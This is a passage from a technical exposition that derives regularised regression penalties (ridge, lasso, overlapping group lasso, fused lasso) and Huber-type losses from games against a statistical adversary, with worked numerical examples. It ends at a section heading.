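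The equivalence holds for one data set at a time. With uncorrelated features of mean square one, the Euclidean adversary shortens the vector of cross-moments by a fixed length, whereas ridge shortens it by a fixed proportion. If every response in the example is halved, ridge with μ = 0.572 also halves its coefficients, to (1.27, 0.32). The adversary with ε = 1.5 now faces cross-moments of (2, 0.5), with a length of only 2.06, and reduces them to (0.54, 0.14). With a fixed budget, coefficients therefore shrink by a larger proportion when the relationships in the data are weaker, whereas with a fixed μ the proportion stays the same.

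As with a single budget for the whole data matrix, only the unsquared penalty can return exactly zero. In the example it does so once ε reaches √17 (about 4.12), because the disc then contains the origin. Even the unsquared penalty does not select features one by one. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, prove a general result about sums of Euclidean norms, which implies that when the responses have a continuous distribution, the fitted coefficients are, with probability one, either all zero or all non-zero.

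### Charging the adversary for its shift

A different rule for the adversary produces the ridge penalty exactly, with no conversion. Let the adversary shift the cross-moments by any vector u, however long, but subtract a charge of ‖u‖₂²/μ from its gain. Against fixed coefficients β, a shift of −u adds 2βᵀu to the squared error, so the adversary solves

maximise over u: 2βᵀu − ‖u‖₂²/μ.

The gradient is zero at u = μβ, where the net gain is 2μ‖β‖₂² − μ‖β‖₂² = μ‖β‖₂². The statistician therefore minimises the mean squared error plus μ‖β‖₂², which is the ridge objective.

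With μ = 0.572 in the example, the adversary again shifts the cross-moments by a vector of length 1.5, to (2.545, 0.636). The outcome is the same as under the budget, but the adversary stops for a different reason. As it moves towards the origin, each further step brings a smaller gain and a larger penalty. Near the origin the gain is almost zero and the penalty is at its highest, so the adversary never goes all the way and the ridge estimate does not reach zero. Under a hard budget, shifts within the budget carry no penalty, so an adversary that can reach the origin goes all the way there.

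The charge also changes the guarantee. Under the budget, the error of the safest rule is at most 14.12 for any shift of length up to 1.5, and the result is silent about longer shifts. Under the charge, the value of the game is about 10.18, and the error is at most 10.18 + ‖u‖₂²/0.572 for a shift u of any length. At length 1.5 this is 14.12 again. The charge suits an analyst who thinks that large errors in the cross-moments are less plausible than small ones but who does not want to name a largest possible error. (Adding mean-zero noise to the features also gives exact ridge, as a later section shows.)

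Penalising the adversary in proportion to the norm of the shift, rather than its square, gives the original form of the lasso, which caps the sum of the absolute coefficients at some number t. Suppose the penalty is 2t times the largest shift. If ‖β‖₁ is at most t, the adversary gains nothing by shifting, but if ‖β‖₁ is larger, each extra unit of shift can add more to the loss than to the penalty. The statistician must therefore minimise the ordinary squared error subject to ‖β‖₁ ≤ t.

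Osborne and colleagues obtained the same game as the dual of the capped lasso. Multiplied by 2/n, their dual objective is

(1/n)‖y‖₂² − (1/n)‖Xβ‖₂² − 2t maxⱼ|(1/n)Xⱼᵀ(y − Xβ)|.

The first two terms are the conditional variance of a response with conditional mean βᵀx and the observed second moment. The adversary of the previous section maximises this variance. The last term is the charge. In the example with t = 2.5, the charge is 5 per unit of the largest shift, and the adversary chooses a largest shift of 1.5. The fit is (2.5, 0), and the value of the game is 21 − 6.25 − 7.5 = 7.25, which is the mean squared error of that fit on the recorded data.

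These rules work for any norm:

| What the adversary may do | What the statistician minimises |
|---|---|
| Shift by u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε, free of charge | Squared error plus 2ε‖β‖_* |
| Shift by any u, at a charge of 2t‖u‖ | Squared error, with ‖β‖_* ≤ t |
| Shift by any u, at a charge of ‖u‖²/μ | Squared error plus μ‖β‖_*² |

Capping the size of the adversary's perturbation is equivalent to adding a penalty on the coefficients. If the adversary is instead penalised in proportion to the size of its perturbation, the result is a cap on the coefficients. With the ℓ∞ norm, the last line gives the square of the ℓ1 norm, which still sets some coefficients to zero. Ridge therefore fails to select features because its penalty uses the Euclidean norm, not because the norm is squared.

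### A limit on each block of features

Between separate limits and a single limit lies a limit on each block. Divide the features into blocks that do not overlap, and let the adversary shift the cross-moments of block g by any vector of length at most ε_g. As the first section showed, limits of this kind give the group lasso penalty, which here is

2 Σ_g ε_g‖β_g‖₂.

Blocks of one feature each give the lasso, and a single block of all features gives the Euclidean penalty. Farnia and Tse also prove the result for other norms within the blocks, so that an ℓq limit on the shift in each block gives a sum of ℓp norms, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

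To see the cases side by side, add the product X₁X₂ to the four-sample example as a third feature. It is uncorrelated with the other two, and its cross-moment with the response is 2. Least squares now gives (4, 1, 2) and reproduces every response. With a limit of 1.5 per block, the safest rules are these:

| Blocks | Fit | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature separately | (2.5, 0, 0.5) | 14.50 |
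| X₁ alone, X₂ together with X₁X₂ | (2.5, 0.33, 0.66) | 14.21 |
| All three features together | (2.69, 0.67, 1.35) | 11.50 |

The lasso drops X₂, whose cross-moment of 1 is within the adversary's budget. When the group lasso puts X₂ in a block with X₁X₂, the adversary has to remove a vector of length √5, or about 2.24, to make the block useless. That exceeds the limit on the block, so both features stay. If the limit rose to √5, the group lasso would drop both.

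The adversary is weaker against larger blocks here because more features share the same limit. An analyst can treat large and small blocks alike by raising the limit with block size. If the typical error in a single cross-moment is ε, the error vector for a block of k features has a length of about ε√k. Setting ε_g to this value reproduces the weights of Yuan and Lin. In the example, the limit on the pair becomes 2.12, and its coefficients shrink to about (0.05, 0.10).

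The Euclidean limit has two further consequences within a block. If the analyst replaces the columns of a block by a rotation of them, the permitted shifts rotate too and the predictions stay the same, which is not true of the lasso. And features that nearly duplicate each other receive nearly equal coefficients. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Robust Grouped Variable Selection Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this for absolute error and for logistic regression, and a similar argument works for squared error. At the fit, each feature in a block with non-zero coefficients satisfies

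(1/n)Xⱼᵀr̂ = ε_g β̂ⱼ/‖β̂_g‖₂.

Subtract this equation for one feature from the same equation for another. If both have mean square one and their average product is κ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|β̂ᵢ − β̂ⱼ| ≤ ‖β̂_g‖₂ · s√(2(1 − κ))/ε_g,

where s is the root mean squared error of the fit. For exact copies κ = 1, and the coefficients are equal. The ties that made the lasso unstable in an earlier section do not arise between columns in the same block.

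### Overlapping blocks with every limit in force

Natural groups often overlap. For instance, a gene may belong to several biological pathways, and an analyst may want the model to keep or drop whole pathways. There are two ways to extend the adversary to overlapping groups, and they lead to different penalties. Take three features with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

In the first extension, the analyst states a limit for each group and the shift u must obey all of them at once. With a limit of ε on both groups, this means

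u₁² + u₂² ≤ ε² and u₂² + u₃² ≤ ε².

The adversary can no longer choose the shift in each group independently, because u₂ counts against both limits.

To find its best gain, set ε = 1 and write β as a sum of vectors v^g, one per group, where v^g is zero outside group g. For any such decomposition,

uᵀβ = Σ_g uᵀv^g ≤ Σ_g ‖u_g‖₂‖v^g‖₂ ≤ Σ_g ‖v^g‖₂.

The gain is therefore at most the smallest value of Σ_g ‖v^g‖₂ over all decompositions. Lagrange duality shows that the adversary attains it. Attach multipliers u to the constraint Σ_g v^g = β, which gives

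Σ_g ‖v^g‖₂ + uᵀ(β − Σ_g v^g).

For fixed u, the minimum over the vectors v^g is uᵀβ if ‖u_g‖₂ ≤ 1 for every group, and minus infinity otherwise. Maximising over u is then exactly the adversary's problem, and since the minimisation is convex with linear constraints, the two optimal values are equal. For a general budget the penalty is

2ε min {Σ_g ‖v^g‖₂ : Σ_g v^g = β, with v^g zero outside g}.

Jacob and colleagues introduced this penalty and proved the duality. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (Obozinski, Jacob and Vert, 2011) named it the latent group lasso, after the hidden vectors v^g.

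Farnia and Tse derive the penalty for overlapping groups by copying features. They give each group its own copy of its features, so that the copied groups no longer overlap. The adversary cannot change the features, so the copies add no information, and all copies of a feature have the same cross-moment under every permitted distribution. Limiting the copied groups is therefore equivalent to imposing all the original limits at once. The result for separate blocks then gives the penalty 2εΣ_g‖v^g‖₂, where v^g holds the coefficients of the copies in group g. Predictions depend only on the sum of the v^g, so for any given β the statistician chooses the v^g that sum to β and minimise the penalty.

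The formula for separate blocks applies only after the copying. Inserting the overlapping groups directly would give 2εΣ_g‖β_g‖₂, in which β₂ appears twice, and this is the penalty of a different adversary. Jacob and colleagues also use the copies for computation, since standard group lasso software can fit the enlarged data set. The drawback is that this data set becomes very large when there are many large overlaps.

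### Overlapping blocks with separate sources of error

In the second extension, the shift is a sum of pieces, one for each group:

u = Σ_g z^g, where z^g is zero outside g and ‖z^g‖₂ ≤ ε.

The adversary chooses the pieces independently. Since uᵀβ = Σ_g (z^g)ᵀβ_g, it aligns each piece with the coefficients of its group, and the penalty is the plain sum

2ε Σ_g ‖β_g‖₂,

which Jenatton and colleagues study for arbitrary groups. For the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the adversary may now shift the second cross-moment by up to 2ε, because both pieces can push it in the same direction.

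The choice between the two adversaries depends on what the analyst knows about the error. If several bounds are known to hold for the same error, the adversary must satisfy all of them, which gives the latent penalty. The plain sum is appropriate when the error has several independent sources. For example, one faulty instrument might affect features 1 and 2, and another features 2 and 3. Feature 2 is then less reliable than the other two because it depends on both instruments.

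The adversary with two budgets, which gave a form of the elastic net in an earlier section, has the second structure, with one piece for each feature and another that may affect all features. Jenatton and colleagues note that the usual elastic net squares the ℓ2 norm. The match with the usual form becomes exact if the adversary incurs a quadratic penalty for the shared piece.

With unit budgets, and leaving out the common factor of 2, the two penalties compare as follows:

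| Coefficients | All limits at once | Sum of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.24 | 2.83 |

For (1, 1, 0), the latent penalty is √2, because the decomposition with the smallest total puts everything in the group {1, 2}. The shift (0.71, 0.71, 0) achieves this gain and satisfies both limits. The plain sum adds another 1, because β₂ also belongs to the group {2, 3}. The latent penalty never exceeds the plain sum, since assigning each coefficient to only one of its groups is always a possible decomposition.

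### Which features each penalty keeps

Neither penalty tends to select the second feature alone, even though the table shows that the latent penalty for that feature on its own is 1, compared with 2 under the plain sum. Which coefficients are zero in a fit depends on whether the adversary can still hide the features left out of the model, not on the penalty for the features in it.

Suppose all limits apply at once and the model contains only feature 2. The adversary uses all of both groups' allowance on that feature, leaving none to hide features 1 and 3. If either is still correlated with the residual, it enters the model. If the model contains features 1 and 2, the adversary has used up the allowance of group {1, 2} but still has some of group {2, 3}'s allowance left to hide feature 3. The non-zero coefficients therefore typically form a union of groups, here {1, 2}, {2, 3}, all three features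 or none.

Suppose the sources of error are separate and only feature 1 is in the model. The adversary uses the piece for {1, 2} on feature 1, so the piece for {2, 3} can hide features 2 and 3. The zeros now form a union of groups, so the non-zero coefficients can be those of feature 1 alone, feature 3 alone, all three features or none. Jenatton and colleagues prove that with continuous responses, all sufficiently sparse fits follow this pattern with probability one.

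The three-feature example shows both patterns in the same data. The groups are {X₁, X₂} and {X₂, X₁X₂}, and ε = 2.5. The latent penalty gives coefficients of about (1.58, 0.39, 0), which keeps the whole first group. The plain sum gives (1.5, 0, 0), because the piece for the second group can erase the cross-moments of both X₂ and X₁X₂.

The group lasso sets groups of coefficients to zero, but people often describe it as selecting groups. Obozinski and colleagues trace the confusion between the two penalties to this loose description. The two descriptions agree when the groups don't overlap. When they do, setting one group to zero also removes the features it shares with other groups.

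How much this matters depends on the pattern the analyst expects. Jacob and colleagues describe a layout with 82 features in ten groups of ten, where neighbouring groups share two features. Suppose the relevant features are 25 to 42, which make up groups 4 and 5. The latent penalty can keep exactly these 18 features. The plain sum can discard only whole groups, and it cannot discard groups 3 and 6 without losing relevant features. The smallest set it can keep that includes all the relevant features is therefore 19 to 48.

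The plain sum is better suited to families of patterns in which the intersection of any two patterns is also in the family. For example, if the features are pixels in a grid and the groups are all the half-planes bounded by horizontal and vertical lines, the non-zero coefficients form a rectangle. Jenatton and colleagues show how to work backwards from such a family to the smallest set of groups that generates it. Segments of exactly two neighbouring features don't form such a family, because two of them can overlap in a single feature. They can instead serve as groups for the latent penalty, which keeps unions of groups. Jacob and colleagues apply the latent penalty to networks by making each edge a group, so that the selected features tend to be connected.

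The latent penalty requires more care in setting the budgets. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) warns that group weights matter much more when groups overlap. For example, suppose there are two features with groups {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, and the adversary can shift each feature by at most 1. If the limit on the pair is √2 or more, it never binds, because two shifts of at most 1 cannot have a combined length above √2. The penalty is then the plain lasso. If the limit on the pair is 1 or less, the single limits never bind, and the two features enter or leave the model together. All three groups have an effect only when the pair's limit is between 1 and √2. The usual weights, which grow with the square root of the group's size, give the pair a limit of √2 and so make it redundant. Under the plain sum, by contrast, every group with a positive budget adds to the penalty.

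### The same penalties from other adversaries

The grouped penalties do not depend on the moment game. Chen and Paschalidis obtain them from an adversary who moves the cases themselves and whose average movement may not exceed δ. They measure the movement of a case by the largest of its block movements,

max_g ‖Δ_g‖₂/d_g,

where Δ is the change to the features and d_g a weight. The groups may overlap. Moving a case by Δ changes its residual by Δᵀβ, and by the duality above this is at most the size of the movement times the latent norm of β, with each ‖v^g‖₂ multiplied by d_g. If the loss is the absolute error, the adversary can push every residual away from zero, so the worst case is the mean absolute error plus δ times the latent norm. The same penalty results for logistic regression.

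Because the maximum counts only the largest block movement, an adversary who moves one block can move all the others equally far without using more of the budget. Features that contribute little to the prediction are thus as exposed to the attack as important ones, and the statistician does better to leave them out. This suggests a different explanation from the argument that the maximum picks out the most influential group and ignores the unimportant ones.

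*Distributionally Robust Groupwise Regularization Estimator* (Blanchet and Kang, 2017) proves a similar result for squared error when the groups do not overlap. The budget limits the root mean square of the movements, and the penalty is added to the root of the mean squared error, as in the square-root lasso. A later section explains why the root appears.

An earlier section derived the group lasso from perturbed data matrices. *A Unified Robust Regression Model for Lasso-like Algorithms* (Yang and Xu, 2013) extends the column adversary of Xu and colleagues to a general family of penalties that includes the group lasso. Overlapping groups again require a choice between two adversaries. If every block of columns Δ_g must have a spectral norm of at most η, the theorem of Bertsimas and Copenhaver gives the latent penalty, because the induced norm of Δ is then the largest spectral norm of any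 block. If Δ is instead a sum of separate matrices, one for each group and each with its own limit, their worst-case effects add up and the penalty is the plain sum of group norms.

The family of Yang and Xu also includes the fused lasso, which penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients as well as their size. It is meant for features with a natural order, such as positions along a chromosome, where neighbours should have similar coefficients. In the moment game, the penalty on differences comes from an adversary who may transfer up to ε of cross-moment from any feature to the next, or back. A transfer of t from feature j + 1 to feature j changes uᵀβ by t(βⱼ − βⱼ₊₁), so the best set of transfers adds

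2ε Σⱼ |βⱼ − βⱼ₊₁|

to the squared error. Such transfers do no damage when neighbouring coefficients are equal. They describe data in which the analyst trusts the total relationship between a stretch of features and the response but not its exact location.

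## The bound on the second moment and the Huber function of the prediction

Every penalty derived from the moment game relied on a cap on the mean square of the response, but the cap did not affect the fit because it applied to the distribution as a whole. A cap that applies separately at each value of the features can change the fit as well as the worst-case error, and the rule with the smallest worst-case error may no longer be linear.

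### Why the adversary needs a cap

Without the bound on the second moment, an adversary could add unlimited noise to the response and make every rule's worst-case error infinite. For example, replacing each response Y by Y + 1,000 or Y − 1,000 with equal probability uses none of the budget ε but raises every rule's expected squared error by a million.

The problem is not peculiar to moments. It also arises for an adversary who may replace a small fraction of the cases by anything at all, as Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, explain. Their remedy is to learn from the data a bounded region that holds most of the probability, confine the adversary to that region, and control the remainder with a condition on its moments. (Adversaries with a Wasserstein budget need a limit on mean square movement for a similar reason, as a later section shows.)

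Farnia and Tse's introductory example fixes the overall second moment of the response, E[Y²], at its observed value, but their proof for squared error requires the bound E[Y²|X = x] ≤ ρ² at every feature value x.

### One cap for the whole distribution

An overall cap enters the value of the game only as a constant. Four samples with a single feature show this, and they will also serve for the other cap:

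| Feature x | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response y | −2.8 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The mean square of the feature is 5, the cross-moment is 5.4, and the mean square of the response is 6.8. With ε = 0.4, the adversary lowers the cross-moment to 5, so the lasso slope is 5/5 = 1. The lasso predicts 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 3, and its predictions have a mean square of 5.

Every response within the moment budget has a mean square of at least 5. If ρ² is at least 5, the rule with slope 1 is therefore the safest, and its worst-case error is ρ² − 5. This is 1.8 if the cap equals the observed 6.8, and 95 if the cap is 100. If ρ² is below 5, no distribution meets the constraints. For any data and any norm, an overall cap either leaves the penalised fit unchanged or is too low for any distribution to meet the constraints.

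However, an overall cap only loosely limits the response at any single feature value. If the response were zero at all but one of n recorded points, its average at the remaining point could be as large as ρ√n.

### A cap at every feature value

If the cap holds at each x separately, the conditional mean g(x) must lie between −ρ and ρ, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. After choosing g(x), the adversary adds noise until the mean square at x reaches ρ², so the conditional variance is ρ² − g(x)². It still chooses the g with the smallest mean square that the moment budget permits, but now only among functions that stay between −ρ and ρ.

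The Lagrangian argument from the original game carries over. Let a be the vector of multipliers for the cross-moments, and call z = aᵀx the linear score at x. The problem again splits into one small problem for each feature value, in which the adversary picks a mean μ to solve

maximise zμ − μ² subject to |μ| ≤ ρ.

Without the constraint, the best μ is z/2 and the maximum is z²/4. If |z| is at most 2ρ, this choice is available. If z is larger than 2ρ, the expression is still rising when μ reaches ρ, so the adversary stops there and obtains ρz − ρ². Negative scores work the same way with the sign reversed. The maximum is therefore

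h(z) = z²/4 if |z| ≤ 2ρ, and ρ|z| − ρ² if |z| > 2ρ.

This is a Huber function. The quadratic and linear pieces meet at |z| = 2ρ, where both have the value ρ² and slopes of size ρ. Putting the small problems together with the dual norm from the moment budget gives the value of the game:

max E[Var(Y|X)] = ρ² + min over a of {(1/n) Σᵢ [h(aᵀxᵢ) − yᵢaᵀxᵢ] + ε‖a‖_*}.

The safest prediction at x is the adversary's conditional mean there, the μ that solved the small problem. It equals half the linear score, clipped to the interval from −ρ to ρ. In terms of the regression coefficients β = a/2, the prediction is βᵀx when |βᵀx| ≤ ρ, and otherwise ρ or −ρ, according to the sign of βᵀx.

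### What the Huber function measures

The argument of h is the score, which depends on the features and coefficients but not on the response. This distinguishes it from Huber's better-known loss, which applies such a function to the residual and is the subject of the next section. The difference is easier to see after adding the constant yᵢ² to each term of the sum. The contribution of a sample then becomes

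(yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² − (|βᵀxᵢ| − ρ)₊²,

where (t)₊ is t if t is positive and zero otherwise. The first part is the ordinary squared error of the unclipped rule. The second part subtracts the square of the overshoot, the amount by which the unclipped prediction passes the cap. If there is no overshoot, the sample contributes its full squared error, however large its residual.

In *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019) derive a more general form of this formula, up to a factor of two. They replace the interval from −ρ to ρ with any closed convex set of permitted predictions. The prediction is then the point in the set nearest to the score, and the loss is the score's squared error minus its squared distance from the set.

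The statistician does not minimise the squared error of the clipped predictions directly because it is not a convex function of the coefficients, so a search could stop at a poor local minimum. Blondel and colleagues show that the loss with the overshoot subtracted is convex and, for responses within the set, never smaller than the squared error of the clipped prediction. For example, suppose ρ = 2.8 and the unclipped prediction is 4.8, so the clipped prediction is 2.8. A response of 2.8 contributes 2² − 2² = 0 to the loss, which equals the squared error of the clipped prediction. A response of 2.4 contributes 2.4² − 2² = 1.76, while the squared error of the clipped prediction is only 0.4² = 0.16.

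If the response is a label, −1 or 1, and ρ = 1, the formula gives the modified Huber loss used in classification, up to a factor of four. The loss is zero when the unclipped prediction has the right sign and a size of at least 1, quadratic when the prediction lies between −1 and 1, and linear when it has the wrong sign and a size greater than 1. Blondel and colleagues obtain the modified Huber loss by restricting predicted probabilities to the interval from 0 to 1.

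### The clipped rule in the example

Let ρ = 2.8 in the example. The lasso predicts 3 at x = 3, but under this cap the average response there cannot exceed 2.8. The adversary therefore cannot choose g(x) = x, the regression function it chose under the overall cap.

The adversary still has to keep the cross-moment at 5 or more. If the means at x = 1 and x = 3 are g₁ and g₃, and those at −1 and −3 are −g₁ and −g₃, the cross-moment is (g₁ + 3g₃)/2. The adversary sets g₃ to its limit of 2.8, which contributes 4.2. The remaining 0.8 must come from the points x = ±1, so g₁ = 1.6. This corresponds to β = 1.6, with unclipped predictions of 1.6 at x = 1 and 4.8 at x = 3.

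| Feature | Recorded response | Lasso | Robust rule | Adversary's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 with probability 0.79, otherwise −2.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.8 | always 2.8 |

The noise is now all at the inner points, because at x = 3 the square of the mean, 2.8², already equals the cap on the second moment. The conditional variance is 2.8² − 1.6² = 5.28 at the inner points and zero at the outer ones, so the value of the game is 2.64.

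The worst-case error of the lasso under the same cap is 2.84. Clipping its predictions at 2.8 after fitting reduces this only to 2.82, because clipping corrects the impossible prediction at x = 3 but leaves the prediction at x = 1 too low. The lasso's slope of 1 relies on the outer points contributing 4.5 to the cross-moment. They can contribute only 4.2, so the inner points must contribute more. Using the Huber function accounts for this because it makes the clipping part of the fit.

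In this example, the robust rule also fits the recorded data better than any straight line through the origin. Its mean squared error is 0.32, compared with 1 for the lasso and 0.97 for least squares. It fits better because the responses level off as the feature grows, as a clipped line does. With other responses, its advantage on the recorded data could be smaller.

### From lasso to no solution

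As ρ falls, the example passes through three regimes:

| Cap ρ | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 | 3 | ρ² − 5 |
| 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.36 |
| 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.64 |
| 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| below 2.5 | none | none | none |

When ρ is at least 3, the fit is the lasso fit. When ρ is between 2.5 and 3, the outer predictions equal the cap and the slope is β = 10 − 3ρ, so a tighter cap makes the rule steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends. At ρ = 2.5, the rule is a step function that depends only on the sign of x.

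Below 2.5 the cap contradicts the moment budget. The largest cross-moment that a conditional mean within the cap can produce is ρ times the average of |x|, or 2ρ, and the budget requires at least 5. The statistician's problem fails in a corresponding way. Once β exceeds ρ, every prediction in the example is at the cap, and the part of the objective that depends on β is

(4ρ − 10)β.

If ρ is below 2.5, this falls without limit as β grows, so there is no minimum. If ρ is exactly 2.5, it is flat, and every β of 2.5 or more gives the same predictions on the data. An analyst who sees the coefficients grow at every step of the computation should therefore check the cap before looking for a fault in the software.

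With several features, some distribution meets the constraints if and only if every β satisfies

ρ · (1/n) Σᵢ |βᵀxᵢ| ≥ βᵀm − ε‖β‖_*,

where m is again the vector of observed cross-moments. The left-hand side is the most that a conditional mean within the cap can contribute in the direction β, and the right-hand side is the least that the moment budget requires. A simpler sufficient condition is that ρ is at least as large as every recorded response in absolute value, since the observed distribution then meets all the constraints. In the example this means ρ ≥ 2.8. Between 2.5 and 2.8 the adversary may not choose the observed distribution, but it can choose others with a slightly smaller cross-moment.

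The middle, clipped regime does not always exist. In the earlier example with two features and ε = 1, the lasso predicts 3 or −3 at every point, so a cap of 3 or more has no effect and a smaller one rules out every distribution. This regime widens when some predictions are much larger than others. With a single feature and 1,000 normally distributed values, it would cover caps from about 1.25 times to more than three times the root mean square of the lasso predictions.

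### When the cap has no effect

Farnia and Tse give a condition under which the analyst can ignore the cap. The analyst first replaces h(z) with z²/4 and solves the resulting penalised least-squares problem for a. If ρ exceeds the largest |aᵀxᵢ| in the data, a also solves the problem with the Huber function. In the example, a is twice the slope, so a = 2 and ρ must exceed 6.

This is twice as much as necessary. The Huber function is quadratic as long as |z| is at most 2ρ, so it is enough that

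ρ ≥ maxᵢ |aᵀxᵢ|/2 = maxᵢ |βᵀxᵢ|,

which is 3 in the example and matches the table. To see that this is sufficient, note that h and z²/4 then have the same value and slope at every recorded score. The penalised least-squares solution therefore satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the Huber problem too, and since that problem is convex, no further check is needed.

The condition is also necessary. Every permitted conditional mean at a recorded point lies between −ρ and ρ. If a penalised least-squares rule predicts p > ρ there, replacing p by ρ lowers the expected squared error at that point by at least (p − ρ)² under every permitted distribution, so the original rule is not the safest. The same argument applies to predictions below −ρ.

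The analyst can fit the lasso with ordinary software and compare its largest prediction with ρ. The Huber function makes a difference only if that prediction exceeds ρ. But the comparison covers only the recorded feature values. With ρ = 3, the lasso is the safest rule at the four points of the example, but it predicts 5 for a new case with x = 5. If the cap is known to hold at new feature values, the prediction there should be 3.

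### Where a value for ρ could come from

The clearest case is a response with a known range, such as a label, a proportion, an examination mark or a reading from an instrument that saturates. If Y always lies between −ρ and ρ, its mean square at every feature value is at most ρ².

The cap on the mean square is weaker than the limit on the range, since it permits occasional responses beyond ρ. However, an analyst who knows the range can use the cap alone and get the same worst case. For a given mean μ, a response between −ρ and ρ has its largest variance when it takes only the values −ρ and ρ. That variance is ρ² − μ², which is also the most the cap allows. The adversary can therefore always reach its best outcome without leaving the range, as it does in the table for ρ = 2.8.

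If the range is not symmetric around zero, the analyst should first subtract its midpoint from the responses and include a constant term in the model. For marks from 0 to 100, the cap without centring would be 100, which permits predictions down to −100. Subtracting 50 lowers the cap to 50, and clipping then keeps every predicted mark between 0 and 100.

When the range is not known, using the largest recorded response instead guarantees only that the constraints are consistent. The average response at some feature value could still be larger, and if the true relationship is linear and the features are unbounded, no finite cap holds everywhere. Once the cap passes the threshold above, raising it further does not change the fit at the recorded points, but a cap that is too low distorts the rule. An analyst who is unsure of ρ therefore has good reason to choose a large value and use the lasso.

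A larger cap weakens the guarantees. In the example, the same rule has a worst-case error of 4 for ρ = 3 and 31 for ρ = 6. The generalisation bound of Farnia and Tse also becomes looser. It limits the difference in worst-case error between the rule learned from the sample and the rule the statistician would choose if the uncertainty set were centred on the true distribution. If |Y| ≤ ρ, the features have length at most B and the budget is Euclidean, the bound is of order Bρ³/(ε√n), so doubling ρ multiplies it by eight.

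### The same cap in prediction for new cases

The same cap appears in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression* (Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy, 2021), which assumes that E[Y²|X = x] is at most ρ² for every x. It analyses an older estimator that fits ordinary least squares and then clips the predictions to the interval from −ρ to ρ. Averaged over samples, this estimator's expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most 8ρ²d/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the features. A method that always returns an unclipped linear rule cannot match this bound, because for some distributions with responses between −ρ and ρ its average excess error is of order ρ², which is no better than always predicting zero.

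They also show that an overall cap would not be enough. Suppose the feature is 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise 0. The response is 0 when the feature is 0. When the feature is 1, the response is either always ρ√n or always −ρ√n. The overall mean square of the response is ρ², and a linear rule predicts it perfectly. But about 37 per cent of large samples contain no case with feature 1, so they do not reveal the sign. Any rule the statistician then chooses has an error of at least ρ² for at least one of the two signs. A cap at every feature value rules out these rare but very large responses. An overall cap is enough in the moment game because its features take only their recorded values in their recorded proportions.

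Clipping after the fit has a weakness that doesn't show in the average over samples. Mourtada and colleagues give an example, here with ρ = 1 and n = 100, in which the feature and response are both 1 with probability 0.99, and otherwise the feature is 10 and the response is 0. The rare case appears four or more times in about 2 per cent of samples. If it appears exactly four times, least squares gives a slope of 0.19, and the clipped predictions have an expected squared error of 0.65 on new cases, compared with 0.50 for the best linear rule.

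The Huber function does much better on this sample, giving a slope of 0.58 and, after clipping, an error of 0.18 when ε = 0. Least squares gives a flatter slope because it heavily penalises predictions far above zero at x = 10, even though clipping would limit the prediction there to at most 1. This effect is weaker in a fit that includes the clipping. This is only one example, and it suits a rule that levels off, so it does not establish a general advantage. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability and not just on average, Mourtada and colleagues construct a more complex non-linear estimator, which compares clipped linear rules by medians of their average errors over separate blocks of data.

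## Huber's loss on residuals and outliers in the response

The Huber function of the prediction, discussed in the previous section, caps what a rule may predict. Statisticians more often apply the same function to the residual, to protect a fit against responses that are badly wrong, such as those with a misplaced decimal point.

### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 Peter Huber studied regression without features, where the task is to estimate the centre θ of a distribution from observations θ + W. He assumed that the error W follows

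F = (1 − α)Φ + αH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, α is a known fraction, and H is an unknown symmetric distribution that produces the gross errors. The statistician picks a loss L and estimates θ by minimising the sum of L(yᵢ − θ). Squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median.

Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe this as a game in which the statistician chooses L, nature chooses H, and the statistician pays the asymptotic variance of the estimate,

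V = E[ψ(W)²]/(E[ψ′(W)])²,

where ψ is half the derivative of L. For the mean, ψ(r) = r, so nature can make V as large as it likes by moving H far from the centre.

Nature's best choice is the F with the least Fisher information, which measures how precisely the observations can locate θ. Its density is

(1 − α)φ(w) if |w| ≤ k, and (1 − α)φ(k)e^(−k(|w| − k)) if |w| > k,

where φ is the standard normal density. The total probability must be one, which determines k. TU Berlin's *Robust Estimation* gives the resulting equation as

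2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = α/(1 − α).

The density is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. Huber had expected much heavier tails, but enormous errors are easy to recognise, so errors that could pass for ordinary ones do more harm.

The best estimator against this density is maximum likelihood, which minimises the sum of the negative log-densities. Up to constants, that means using the loss

L(r) = r² if |r| ≤ k, and 2k|r| − k² if |r| > k.

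No density available to the adversary gives Huber's estimator a larger variance than the density above, so the loss and that density form a saddle point. With 5 per cent contamination, k is about 1.40 and the worst-case variance is 1.26, compared with 1.74 for the median and infinity for the mean. With the same k but no contamination, Huber's estimator has a variance of 1.05, compared with 1 for the mean. Once all the contamination lies beyond k, moving it further out has no effect, because |ψ| never exceeds k.

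Huber later extended the theory to regression, where k is measured in standard deviations of the noise. The protection weakens when there are few samples per coefficient. For independent normal features and m samples per coefficient, Donoho and Montanari show that the worst-case variance of a coefficient, with the best k, is

1/(I − 1/m),

where I is the least Fisher information. At 5 per cent contamination this is 1.26 when m is very large, 1.68 for m = 5 and 3.38 for m = 2. If 1/m reaches I, the variance has no bound. For m = 2 this happens at 19 per cent contamination.

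### Correcting responses at a price

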